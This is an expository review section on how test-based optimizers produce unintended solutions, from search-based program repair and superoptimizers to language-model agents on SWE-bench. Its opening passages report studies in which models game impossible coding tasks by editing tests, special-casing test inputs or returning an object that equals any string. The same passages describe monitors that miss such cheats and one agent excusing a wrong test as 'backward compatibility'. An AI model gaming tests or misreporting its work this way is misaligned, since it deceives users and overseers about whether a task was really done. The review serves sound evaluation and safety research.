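*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for a judge. It takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the task description. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, for example requiring f(2) = 5 where the description implies 4. The "conflicting" version requires both values. The instructions tell models to stop and report flawed tests. No program that follows the description can pass, so c is zero and every pass is unintended. The pass rate therefore measures how often a model exploits the tests when allowed up to ten submissions. It does not give the unintended share on ordinary tasks, where models can also pass with intended solutions.

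On impossible versions of SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short algorithmic problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test inputs or counted how often the test had called it, and GPT-5 once returned an object that compared as equal to any string. More capable models generally cheated more, but Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

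In some comparisons, the instructions affected the cheating rate more than the choice of model did. On conflicting algorithmic problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and honest performance on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

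Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026, and GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 episodes. In a companion study of written dilemmas, the same model never endorsed a shortcut. Three models cheated in a combined 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of them. The tasks and prompts differed from those of Zhong and colleagues, so the 86% figure does not show that cheating has increased since GPT-5.

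The ground truth here is also imperfect. Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that either the official fix or an empty change could pass. But neither can pass a test file that crashes, so this filter does not remove such files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the alteration itself had broken the test file in 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. These tasks probably lower the measured rates, because even a program written to satisfy the altered test would fail.

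Researchers can also use impossible tasks to test the language-model monitors that look for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of known cheats on the algorithmic problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where one agent passed off following a wrong test as "backward compatibility". If better exploits are harder to detect, missed cheats distort the trend in measured cheating rates as well as their level. Suppose the true rate stays at 20% while the share of cheats that a monitor catches drops from 86% to 42%. The measured rate would then fall from 17% to 8%, and the models would appear to cheat less.

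### Confounders

Stronger search can reach harder tasks, but the evidence on how difficulty affects cheating is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. These results may be compatible, because an impossible task can never be solved honestly, so difficulty only makes the cheat harder to build, whereas in a game it makes honest wins rarer. Program length also matters. In the worst tenth of runs in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length.

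Leaks in training data can raise u, because a model that saw the tests can reproduce the expected outputs, or c, because a model that saw the official solution can reproduce it. Stroebl and colleagues did not check for such leaks. Agents can also find the official fix while they work. Most of the drop that Luo and colleagues measured in the newest models came from fewer retrievals of the official fix from version history, which fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models and from 84 to 1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues did not equalize access to that history, so they decline to attribute the drop to better alignment.

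Developers also train newer models not to cheat, so new releases tend to be both more capable and less inclined to cheat. A falling rate of cheating could come from greater capability, from this training, or from concealment. METR warns that if visible misbehavior drops sharply in future models, they may have learned to evade detection.

### What an ideal study would report

An ideal study would publish the number of attempts, accepted solutions and unintended solutions for every task, so that readers could compute all three rates. It would test several models, each at several sample budgets, with the same prompt, tools and network access. For each model, it would report the share of solutions that were unintended, both on all the tasks that model solved and on only the tasks that every model solved. It would also include an impossible version of each task, to measure how often a model cheats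 when no honest solution exists.

To separate capability from restraint, the researchers would compare versions of one model from before and after its developer penalized cheating, matched for honest accuracy. For searches that use a solver, they would vary the time limit and the search space separately and count the queries that timed out. They would also plant unintended solutions as ingenious as any the strongest search can produce. For each detection method, they would report the fraction of planted solutions it caught at each level of optimizer strength and its false alarms on solutions known to be good.

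## Search-based program repair

An automated program repair tool takes a faulty program and its tests, and searches for a code change that makes every test pass. At least one test must fail at the start to reveal the fault. The tests that already pass are meant to stop the tool from breaking something else.

Most of the early tools used a method called generate-and-validate. The tool first runs the tests and records which statements each test executes. Statements that run in failing tests but seldom in passing ones are the most likely to be faulty, so the tool ranks them highest. It then makes small edits at the top-ranked statements, such as deleting a line or adding a condition to an `if`. It runs the tests on each edited program and returns the first one that passes them all.

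Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every supplied test, and overfitting if it passes them all but is also incorrect. The unintended share is therefore the fraction of plausible patches that overfit. Because the tool stops at its first plausible patch, the result depends heavily on the order in which it tries candidates.

### From GenProg to Prophet

GenProg, the tool behind the empty-list sorting program, builds patches by deleting statements and copying others from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got some logic wrong in one place probably got it right in another. It scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes, then mutates and recombines the better patches. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that this score gives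 the search almost no guidance, because most faults in GenProg's benchmark made only one test fail. In those cases, the broken program and a finished repair were one test apart, with no intermediate score to reward partial progress.

RSRepair drops GenProg's evolutionary search and tries single random edits instead. It runs the most informative tests first and abandons a candidate as soon as one test fails. Its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg. AE searches deterministically and tries to recognize equivalent edits to avoid testing the same change twice. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, by deleting a statement, inserting an early return, or forcing a branch to go one way.

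SPR (staged program repair) concentrates on conditions. It inserts a placeholder condition and checks whether any sequence of true and false answers would make the tests pass. It looks for a real condition that gives those answers only if such a sequence exists, so it avoids testing many candidates that cannot pass. SPR searches in a hand-written order. Prophet searches the same candidates in an order learned from human developers' patches, based on features of each patch and the code around it.

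Long and Rinard, who built SPR and Prophet, compared the tools on 69 faults in large open-source programs. GenProg and RSRepair each produced a correct patch for one fault, AE and Kali each for two, SPR for 11 and Prophet for 15. Most of the correct patches from SPR and Prophet lie outside the older tools' search spaces, so up to this point, a richer search space led to more correct patches.

### Patches that delete the feature

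GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults. Qi and colleagues examined the published patches and found plausible patches for only 18 faults and correct ones for two. The 69 faults above are from the same benchmark, excluding 36 that were actually deliberate changes of functionality.

Of the 414 published patches, 304 failed tests they had supposedly passed. The specification for libtiff, an image library, was weak because 73 of its 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. The checker for the php interpreter was unsound. The script that ran the tests was written in php, and the test harness ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch that crashed the interpreter could also crash the script, and the harness counted the crash as a pass.

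The remaining 110 GenProg patches were plausible, and 5 of them were correct. For RSRepair, 4 of 44 plausible patches were correct, and for AE, 3 of 27. About 90% or more of each tool's plausible patches were therefore incorrect. Most of the plausible patches amounted to a single deletion or early return: 104 of GenProg's, 37 of RSRepair's and 22 of AE's.

Deletion works so often because many features have only one test, and that test is the one that fails. Removing the feature therefore removes the failure without breaking any other test. One libtiff fault was an overflow check that fired when it should not have. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

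Kali produced plausible patches for 27 faults and correct patches for three, at least matching the other three tools on both counts. Kali could only delete code, yet it exploited the tests as readily as the more elaborate searches did. This doesn't fit well with the simplest view, that exploitation increases with optimizer strength, because exploits this easy don't need a strong optimizer.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, wrote a new test to expose each overfitting patch, and reran GenProg on the same faults. It produced 13 new patches, all overfitting, for two of the faults. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. In the notation used earlier, c was zero or close to it for these faults, so a better specification could only make GenProg return no patch instead of a wrong one. The main reason is probably that GenProg's search space held no correct patches,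 rather than that its search could not reach them, because SPR's space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults and only three of those patches are in GenProg's.

This episode gives the review view mixed support. When Qi and colleagues checked the patches, they found every case clear-cut and could write a test to prove each patch wrong. But several earlier papers had analysed these patches without systematically checking whether they were correct. One had asked developers to do maintenance tasks on patched code and concluded that GenProg's patches were as maintainable as human ones. However, these were research outputs that nobody had to deploy, and a maintainer about to ship the gzip patch might have noticed the problem sooner.

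### Held-out tests

Judging patches by hand is slow and open to dispute. Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second test suite instead in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. For each program, the instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and a tool generated another to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave the repair tools one suite and tested the resulting patches on the other.

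GenProg patched 60% of the faulty programs and RSRepair 57%, using the instructor's tests as the specification. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the median AE patch passed 50%. These pass rates are for single patches, so they can't be compared directly with an unintended share. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg and RSRepair were more likely to break held-out behaviour than to fix it.

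One patch shows how this happens. A student's function for the median of three numbers returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, working from the generated tests, made the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), had a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number, so the patched function passed all six. On (6, 2, 8) it returned 8, although the student's original function had correctly returned 6.

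Those six tests were weak even though they covered every branch of a correct solution. Smith and colleagues found that patches built on the generated suite generalized much worse than those built on the instructor's suite. They also gave the tools random samples of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructor's tests, and patches improved as the share grew. The comparison was controlled, with the same programs and tools throughout, but the effect was not large.

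The students' own repairs also overfitted, and the difference between their repairs and the tools' was not statistically significant. Letting several GenProg patches vote on each output did not help, because the patches tended to make the same mistakes.

### Repair by solving constraints

GenProg and similar tools generate an edit and then test it, while tools such as Angelix derive the edit from the tests. Angelix replaces a suspect expression with an unknown, works out which values would make the program produce the right outputs, and uses a solver to construct an expression with those values. Suppose x is 1, y is 2 and the expression must equal 1. Both `y - x` and `x` fit. If the faulty code was `x - y`, Angelix selects `y - x` because it is the candidate closest to the original.

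The solver guarantees that the new expression meets the constraints, but these come from the same incomplete tests. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) compared Angelix, its predecessor SemFix, and two versions of Angelix that used other solvers (CVC4 and an enumerative one). They ran all four on the student programs and on faults from a programming contest, and counted a patch as overfitting if it failed any held-out test.

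| Tool | Overfitting patches, student programs | Overfitting patches, contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with enumerative solver | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

Angelix did best on both sets. Le and colleagues suggest that the two substitute solvers did worse because they ignore the original expression. Most of a faulty program is usually right, so a repair's closeness to the original is evidence, beyond what the tests provide, that it does what the programmer intended.

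More tests helped less here than in the experiments of Smith and colleagues. When the tools received three quarters of the available tests instead of a quarter, Angelix's unintended share fell only from 84% to 79% on the student programs and from 88% to 79% on the contest programs. Le and colleagues also varied how many tests Angelix used to work out its constraints. By default it starts with two and adds others as candidates fail. When it used all the visible tests from the start, it produced more plausible patches for the contest programs (126 instead of 81), but the unintended share rose from 54% to 81%, so the number of patches that passed the held-out tests fell from 37 to 24. On the student programs, the same change lowered the unintended share slightly. The contest programs had about three visible tests each, against about 40 held-out ones, and an expression fitted to three examples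 can easily be wrong on other inputs.

### How rare correct patches are

Long and Rinard measured both what a search space contains and what a tool returns from it. They built 16 search spaces for each of the 69 faults, or 1,104 in all. Each space covered the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspect statements, with or without a richer set of conditions and with or without a richer set of replacement values. The baseline covered 200 statements with neither extension.

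For 45 of the faults, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran SPR and Prophet on the other 24 faults in every space, for a total of 768 runs. Each run had a 12-hour limit and continued past its first plausible patch so that they could count the rest. For 15 of the 24 faults, no space contained more than one correct patch, and they found at most four for any fault.

Outside php, the explored spaces typically held hundreds of plausible patches for each correct one, and up to a thousand. In the baseline space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for the non-php faults, of which 7 were correct, and 285 for the php faults, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's 8,471 tests. The other seven programs had between 12 and 773.

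### Search space, ordering and tests

Enlarging the baseline search space never increased the number of faults for which either tool returned a correct patch, although the largest space contained correct patches for all 24 faults and the baseline contained them for only 19. The results below are for the first patch each tool found.

| Search space | Prophet: correct | Prophet: overfitting | Prophet: timed out | SPR: correct | SPR: overfitting | SPR: timed out |
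|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Baseline with richer conditions | 11 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| 2,000 statements, no extensions | 11 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Largest (2,000 statements, both extensions) | 6 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The share of Prophet's patches that were unintended rose from 32% in the baseline search space to 65% in the largest. On the php faults alone, Prophet produced 10 correct and 3 overfitting patches in the baseline space, compared with 4 correct and 4 overfitting patches in the largest, with 5 timeouts.

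Enlarging the search space by adding statements mostly produced timeouts. Enlarging it with richer conditions, which let a patch use "less than" and "greater than" and compare two program values, produced overfitting patches instead. On php, the richer conditions changed Prophet's results from 10 correct and 3 overfitting patches to 7 correct and 6 overfitting, with no timeouts. Outside php, they raised the number of plausible patches Prophet found from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from 7 to 6.

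SPR's first patches did not change with the richer conditions. The harm from a larger space therefore depends on where the new candidates fall in the search order, and SPR's order was already worse.

The table shows the effects of ordering and of the tests together, giving the unintended share in the baseline space. Its top row is the expected share when choosing at random among the plausible patches that Prophet found for each fault.

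| How the tool chooses a patch | php faults | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| At random among plausible patches | 50% | 91% |
| SPR's hand-written order | 25% (3 of 12) | 78% (7 of 9) |
| Prophet's learned order | 23% (3 of 13) | 44% (4 of 9) |

Prophet's learned order made a large difference where the tests were weak but hardly any on php, where strong tests left few overfitting patches to avoid and SPR's cruder rules did nearly as well. Strong tests also matter less to a tool that has another source of information about what the programmer wanted. ClearView, which Long and Rinard cite, got this information by learning from normal runs which conditions usually hold in a program, and it made patches that restored them. It blocked attacks on nine of ten vulnerabilities in Firefox, trying at most three patches for each.

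The unintended share is lower on php in every row, and SPR's gap of 53 points is larger than any effect of ordering or of the search space. For random choice the gap is 41 points, slightly less than the 47 points that Prophet's order gained over random choice on the other faults. But php differs from the other programs in more than its tests, since it is an interpreter of a million lines and its faults may be easier to repair. The evidence is more modest when the programs are held fixed. Extra tests improved patches somewhat for Smith and colleagues and only a little for Le and colleagues, while Qi and colleagues eliminated the overfitting patches without gaining any correct ones. Stronger tests seem to lower the unintended share, perhaps by more than a better order does, but the gap between php and the other programs is not a reliable measure of that effect.

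### Timeouts and small numbers

A run that times out returns no patch, so it is excluded from the unintended share. In the largest space, Prophet timed out on 7 of the 24 faults, and with more time those runs could have produced either correct or overfitting patches. If all 7 had produced correct patches, 11 of the 24 results would be overfitting, or 46%. In the baseline space, even if both timed-out runs had produced overfitting patches, only 9 of 24 would be, or 38%. Timeouts therefore cannot account for Prophet's rise. They could account for SPR's rise from 48% to 56%, because its possible ranges in the two spaces overlap.

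All of Prophet's additional timeouts were on php. On the other programs, some patch usually passed the weak tests within 12 hours, whether or not it was correct. The php tests were stricter, so the search often had to continue. The time limit therefore matters more when tests are strict, and a faster computer would change the php figures most.

The counts of correct patches are also very small. Prophet lost a net four correct patches under the richer conditions. If the direction of each change were random, four faults would all change in the same direction one time in eight. The 16 settings are not 16 separate experiments, because they reuse the same 24 faults. The counts of plausible patches run into the thousands, but most come from a few faults. One libtiff fault supplied 1,703 of Prophet's 2,564.

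Long and Rinard ran the tools only on faults for which at least one search space contained a correct patch, and a developer cannot know whether a new fault is one of these. For the other 45 faults, every plausible patch in these spaces overfits, so the unintended share a developer would see is probably well above Prophet's 32%.

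## Program repair by language models

Prophet learned from developers' patches which candidates to try first, but people had written the rules that generated those candidates. A language model writes the changed code directly, without such rules, and its patches tend to resemble human fixes because it learned from human code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that in one group of 133 accepted patches, 15 matched the human fix exactly, apart from comments.

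The model usually works inside an agent, which lets it search the whole repository, edit files and run code. It also receives an ordinary English description of the fault. GenProg had only the tests as a guide to what the program should do, whereas a language model can infer much of this from the description and the surrounding code.

In some set-ups the agent can read or run the tests used to grade its patch, so it can exploit them directly, as in the experiments with impossible tasks. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for program repair by language models, the agent cannot see the tests. An agent that submits a single patch under these conditions cannot search the tests for gaps, so most of its wrong patches that pass should be ordinary mistakes that the tests miss.

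### How SWE-bench judges a fix

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, each built from an issue that the project's developers had already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the agent's patch must pass two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, and a script reads the results from the test log.

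Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI selected it in 2024 after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a valid fix. Some studies also use the 300-task SWE-bench Lite.

### Re-examining accepted patches

Wang and colleagues examined the 877 patches that three leading agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When they ran each project's full test suite, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to compare a patch with the human fix and write tests that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fix.

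A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct. They could not decide on the other 51, because the issue did not say which behaviour its author wanted. They extrapolated from the 22, added the patches that only the full test suite had caught, and estimated that 11% of accepted patches are wrong. If the 51 undecided patches were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. More testing would not narrow this range much, because it comes from ambiguity in the issues.

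In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests, and checked by hand the cases where an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results. One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test removed values from both of the function's inputs at once. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed, so it failed whenever only one input had a missing value.

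They also repaired the script that reads the test logs, which had recorded some test names wrongly in more than half the tasks. Together, the new tests and the repaired script exposed 176 wrongly accepted patches on Lite and 169 on Verified. Nearly half of those on Verified (79) had been accepted because the original script was an unsound checker.

UTBoost applied the same method to systems ranging from ChatGPT 3.5 to the agents of late 2024. Its leaderboards before and after correction imply that about 5% of accepted patches on Lite were wrong, and about 2% on Verified. The share was 4.3% for the highest-scoring third of entries on Lite and 4.6% for the lowest-scoring third, compared with 1.9% and 2.6% on Verified. Better agents solved many more tasks, but the share of their accepted patches that were wrong was about the same.

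These shares are low mainly because UTBoost misses many incorrect patches. Both studies include 265 accepted patches by the OpenHands agent on Verified, apparently the same ones. UTBoost rejected 6 of them, the full test suite rejected 19, and PatchDiff found a difference in 72.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a stricter method and found a higher figure. They added tests for code that the original tests had not exercised, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to expose them. The strengthened tests rejected 20% of the top 30 agents' previously accepted patches on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so it lost 21% of its accepted patches, about the same share as the average agent. Some of the rejected patches may be valid, however. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, coded the evidence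 from 33 studies and warn that additional tests can reject legitimate alternatives to the human fix.

### Tests written by the model

Real issues rarely come with tests, so many agents write their own and revise the patch until it passes. The agent can then exploit gaps in its own tests, even though the official ones stay hidden.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured test overfitting on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model to write the patch and the test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the model's own test (22%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did (33%).

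If a patch failed the model's own test, the system revised the patch or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passing patches with each model, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. That failure rate of about 60% was roughly two to three times the rate among patches that passed without revision. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in short programs.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried telling the model only whether the patch had passed, without showing it the test. Fewer revised patches passed, and 57–72% of those that did still failed the hidden tests, though each percentage is based on fewer than 20 patches.

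### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

Passing every test does not guarantee that a project would accept a change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them which changes came from a model. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness.

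After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise a change after feedback.

The merge rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points among record-setting models, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

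Even at face value, the slower rise is consistent with a constant or slightly falling share of bad patches among those that passed. The pass rate on METR's tasks rose from 32% to 66% in about fifteen months, or 28 points a year. The average model passed 56% of the tasks and lost 24 points at review, so about 43% of its passing patches fell short. If that share had been 43% for every model, the gap would have widened by 12 points a year because the models passed more tasks. METR measured 9.6 points a year.

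Maintainers also reject changes for reasons unrelated to whether they work. METR recorded whether each rejected change failed to resolve the issue, broke other code or was merely poorly written. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely changed, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. The unintended share is therefore well below METR's figure if the definition of "unintended" ignores style.

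### Tests that reject correct fixes

Some tests have the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks in Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed.
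- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task had not asked for. One task described a single fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 of the 27 issues where they checked for one, but METR had not chosen those issues for their difficulty.

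If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, an agent that did not use any could score at most about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did have inside knowledge and could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version.

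OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 27.4%, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. These figures include tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, which made up 4.1% of the benchmark by the pipeline's count and 9.4% by the engineers'.

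The best pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The pipeline flagged about 23% of the tasks as broken in ways that should make them hard to pass honestly, which leaves 77%, less than the top score. Some of the excess could come from memorized answers, lucky guesses, or official fixes that agents found in the version history, as Luo and colleagues documented. Some tasks may also be less broken than labeled.

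A rising pass rate can mean that models write more correct fixes, that they write more wrong fixes that pass, or that they have seen more of the answers. Somebody has to examine the accepted patches to determine what share of them pass without correctly fixing the bug.

Overly strict tests also distort the unintended share. Suppose an agent produces a correct fix on 60% of attempts and a wrong fix that passes the tests on another 6%. If the tests accept every correct fix, 9% of accepted patches are wrong. If they reject a third of the correct fixes, the share rises to 13%, although the agent's work is the same.

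### The unintended share from 2012 to 2026

Researchers tested the repair tools that came between GenProg and language models mostly on Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs. An early study by Martinez and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that 73 of 84 plausible patches (87%) were wrong. *Attention* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later set of 902 patches from 21 tools contained 654 overfitting ones (73%).

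Part of this fall probably comes from tuning to the benchmark. When researchers added about 200 faults to Defects4J, two of the newer tools did poorly on them: SimFix fixed none and CapGen fixed two. The share of patches that overfit also depends on how researchers collect them. Yang and colleagues used a tool called PraPR to find every plausible patch in a large search space, and 1,905 of its 1,988 patches (96%) were overfitting. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) used 885 patches, also from Defects4J, of which only 57% were overfitting.

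| Tools | Tasks | How researchers identified wrong patches | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, RSRepair and AE (2012–2014) | Faults in C programs | Manual review and new tests | 89–95% |
| SPR and Prophet (2015–2016) | 24 of the C faults, all with a correct patch within reach | Manual review of the first patch found | 48% and 32% |
| Early Java tools (2015) | Defects4J | Manual review | 87% |
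| 21 Java tools (by 2021) | Defects4J | Manual labels | 73% |
| PraPR (studied in 2022) | Larger version of Defects4J | Comparison of every plausible patch with the human fix | 96% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 to agents of late 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | UTBoost's tests and repaired log script | About 2% |
| Three agents (2024) | SWE-bench Verified | Full test suite, PatchDiff and manual review | 11%, or about 31% if all undecided patches are wrong |
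| GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2024–2025) | 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Hidden tests, for patches that passed the model's own test | 33% and 22% |
| Five models (mid-2024 to late 2025) | 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers' decisions, adjusted for strictness | Roughly half |
| Top 30 agents (to early 2026) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-ABS's strengthened tests | 20% |

No study of the older tools uses both the same tasks and the same method as any study of language models. Wu and colleagues therefore decline to pool rates across such studies.

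Even so, the share of unintended patches has probably fallen since 2012. Wang and colleagues' study is the closest match to the manual reviews of GenProg's patches, and its figure is about 31% even if every undecided patch is counted as wrong. Easier tasks might explain some of the difference from GenProg's 95%, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Better proposed patches also contribute, as does access to the tests, since GenProg searched against the same tests that accepted its patches, while agents on SWE-bench normally cannot.

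Among language models, the share shows no clear trend with model strength. It was about the same for strong and weak agents in UTBoost, and METR's results are consistent with a constant share. Ahmed and colleagues found a lower share for the better of their two models, but two models from different developers are too few to establish a trend.

### Subtler errors

The remaining errors look subtler than GenProg's deletions. Of the 22 patches Wang and colleagues judged certainly wrong, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else, 6 resolved it for only some inputs, 3 made unnecessary changes that altered the program's behaviour, and 2 contained plain coding errors. Of all 77 patches they inspected, 27% differed from the human fix because of an extra change, and only 5% because of a missing one.

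One of the wrong patches resembles the libtiff patches that entirely removed an overflow check. In sympy, a mathematics library, a check for imaginary coordinates raised an error on valid points when the user had turned off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check only in that mode, but the library then accepted invalid points there as well. The benchmark's tests did not cover this unusual setting.

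But some subtle errors are easy to catch. Half of the 22 wrong patches failed the project's own full test suite, so a team that ran all its tests would have caught them without reading the code. The shift towards subtler errors may also depend on hiding the tests. When Codex could see the tests for its C compiler, it submitted a table of expected outputs, as crude as anything GenProg produced.

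## Superoptimizers and compilers

A superoptimizer takes a short piece of working code and searches for the shortest or fastest code that computes the same function. Unlike a program-repair tool, which has only tests to define correct behavior, it can use the original code as the specification. It can create a new test at any time by running the original on another input, and for small pieces of code, a solver can compare the two programs on every input at once. If weak tests were the only cause of unintended solutions, superoptimizers should return very few.

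### Massalin's exhaustive search

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a tool for the Motorola 68020 that tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one matched the original program. One result computes the sign of a number (1, 0 or −1) in four instructions without comparisons or jumps, where the ordinary compiler used nine instructions.

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer proved equivalence by reducing the original and the candidate to Boolean expressions. It could check only about 40 programs a second, which limited the search to programs of three instructions. Running each candidate on a few chosen inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second and extended the search to programs of 12 instructions. For the sign function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, then every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin eventually dropped the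 Boolean check, read the programs that passed the tests by hand, and had "yet to find an incorrect program".

Those inputs are about one in two million of the possible 32-bit numbers, and a wrong program can pass tests on all of them. A version of the four-instruction program that used 16-bit arithmetic would pass every test but return 0 for 65,536. However, four instructions cannot hold a table of memorized answers, so a program that short is very unlikely to match two thousand outputs unless it computes something very close to the right function. Preferring the shortest program probably lowered the share of passing programs that were unintended. The programs were also short enough to check by hand, although Massalin does not say how many he checked.

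### STOKE's cost function

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, replaced exhaustive search with random search to reach longer programs. Their tool, STOKE, rewrites code for 64-bit PC processors. It gives each rewrite R of a target program T a cost

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T).

The first term counts the output bits that differ when both programs run on a set of tests, 32 by default, and adds penalties for errors such as reading invalid memory. The second term estimates running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction.

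At each step, STOKE makes a random change, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost, and it keeps one that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). With STOKE's setting of β = 0.1, it keeps a change that raises the cost by 10 about 37% of the time. This lets the search pass through worse programs to reach better ones.

When a rewrite passes every test, STOKE uses a solver to check whether any input would make it behave differently from the target. If the solver finds such an input, STOKE adds it to the tests. STOKE could run fewer than 100 solver checks a second, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs, so it had to screen rewrites mostly with tests.

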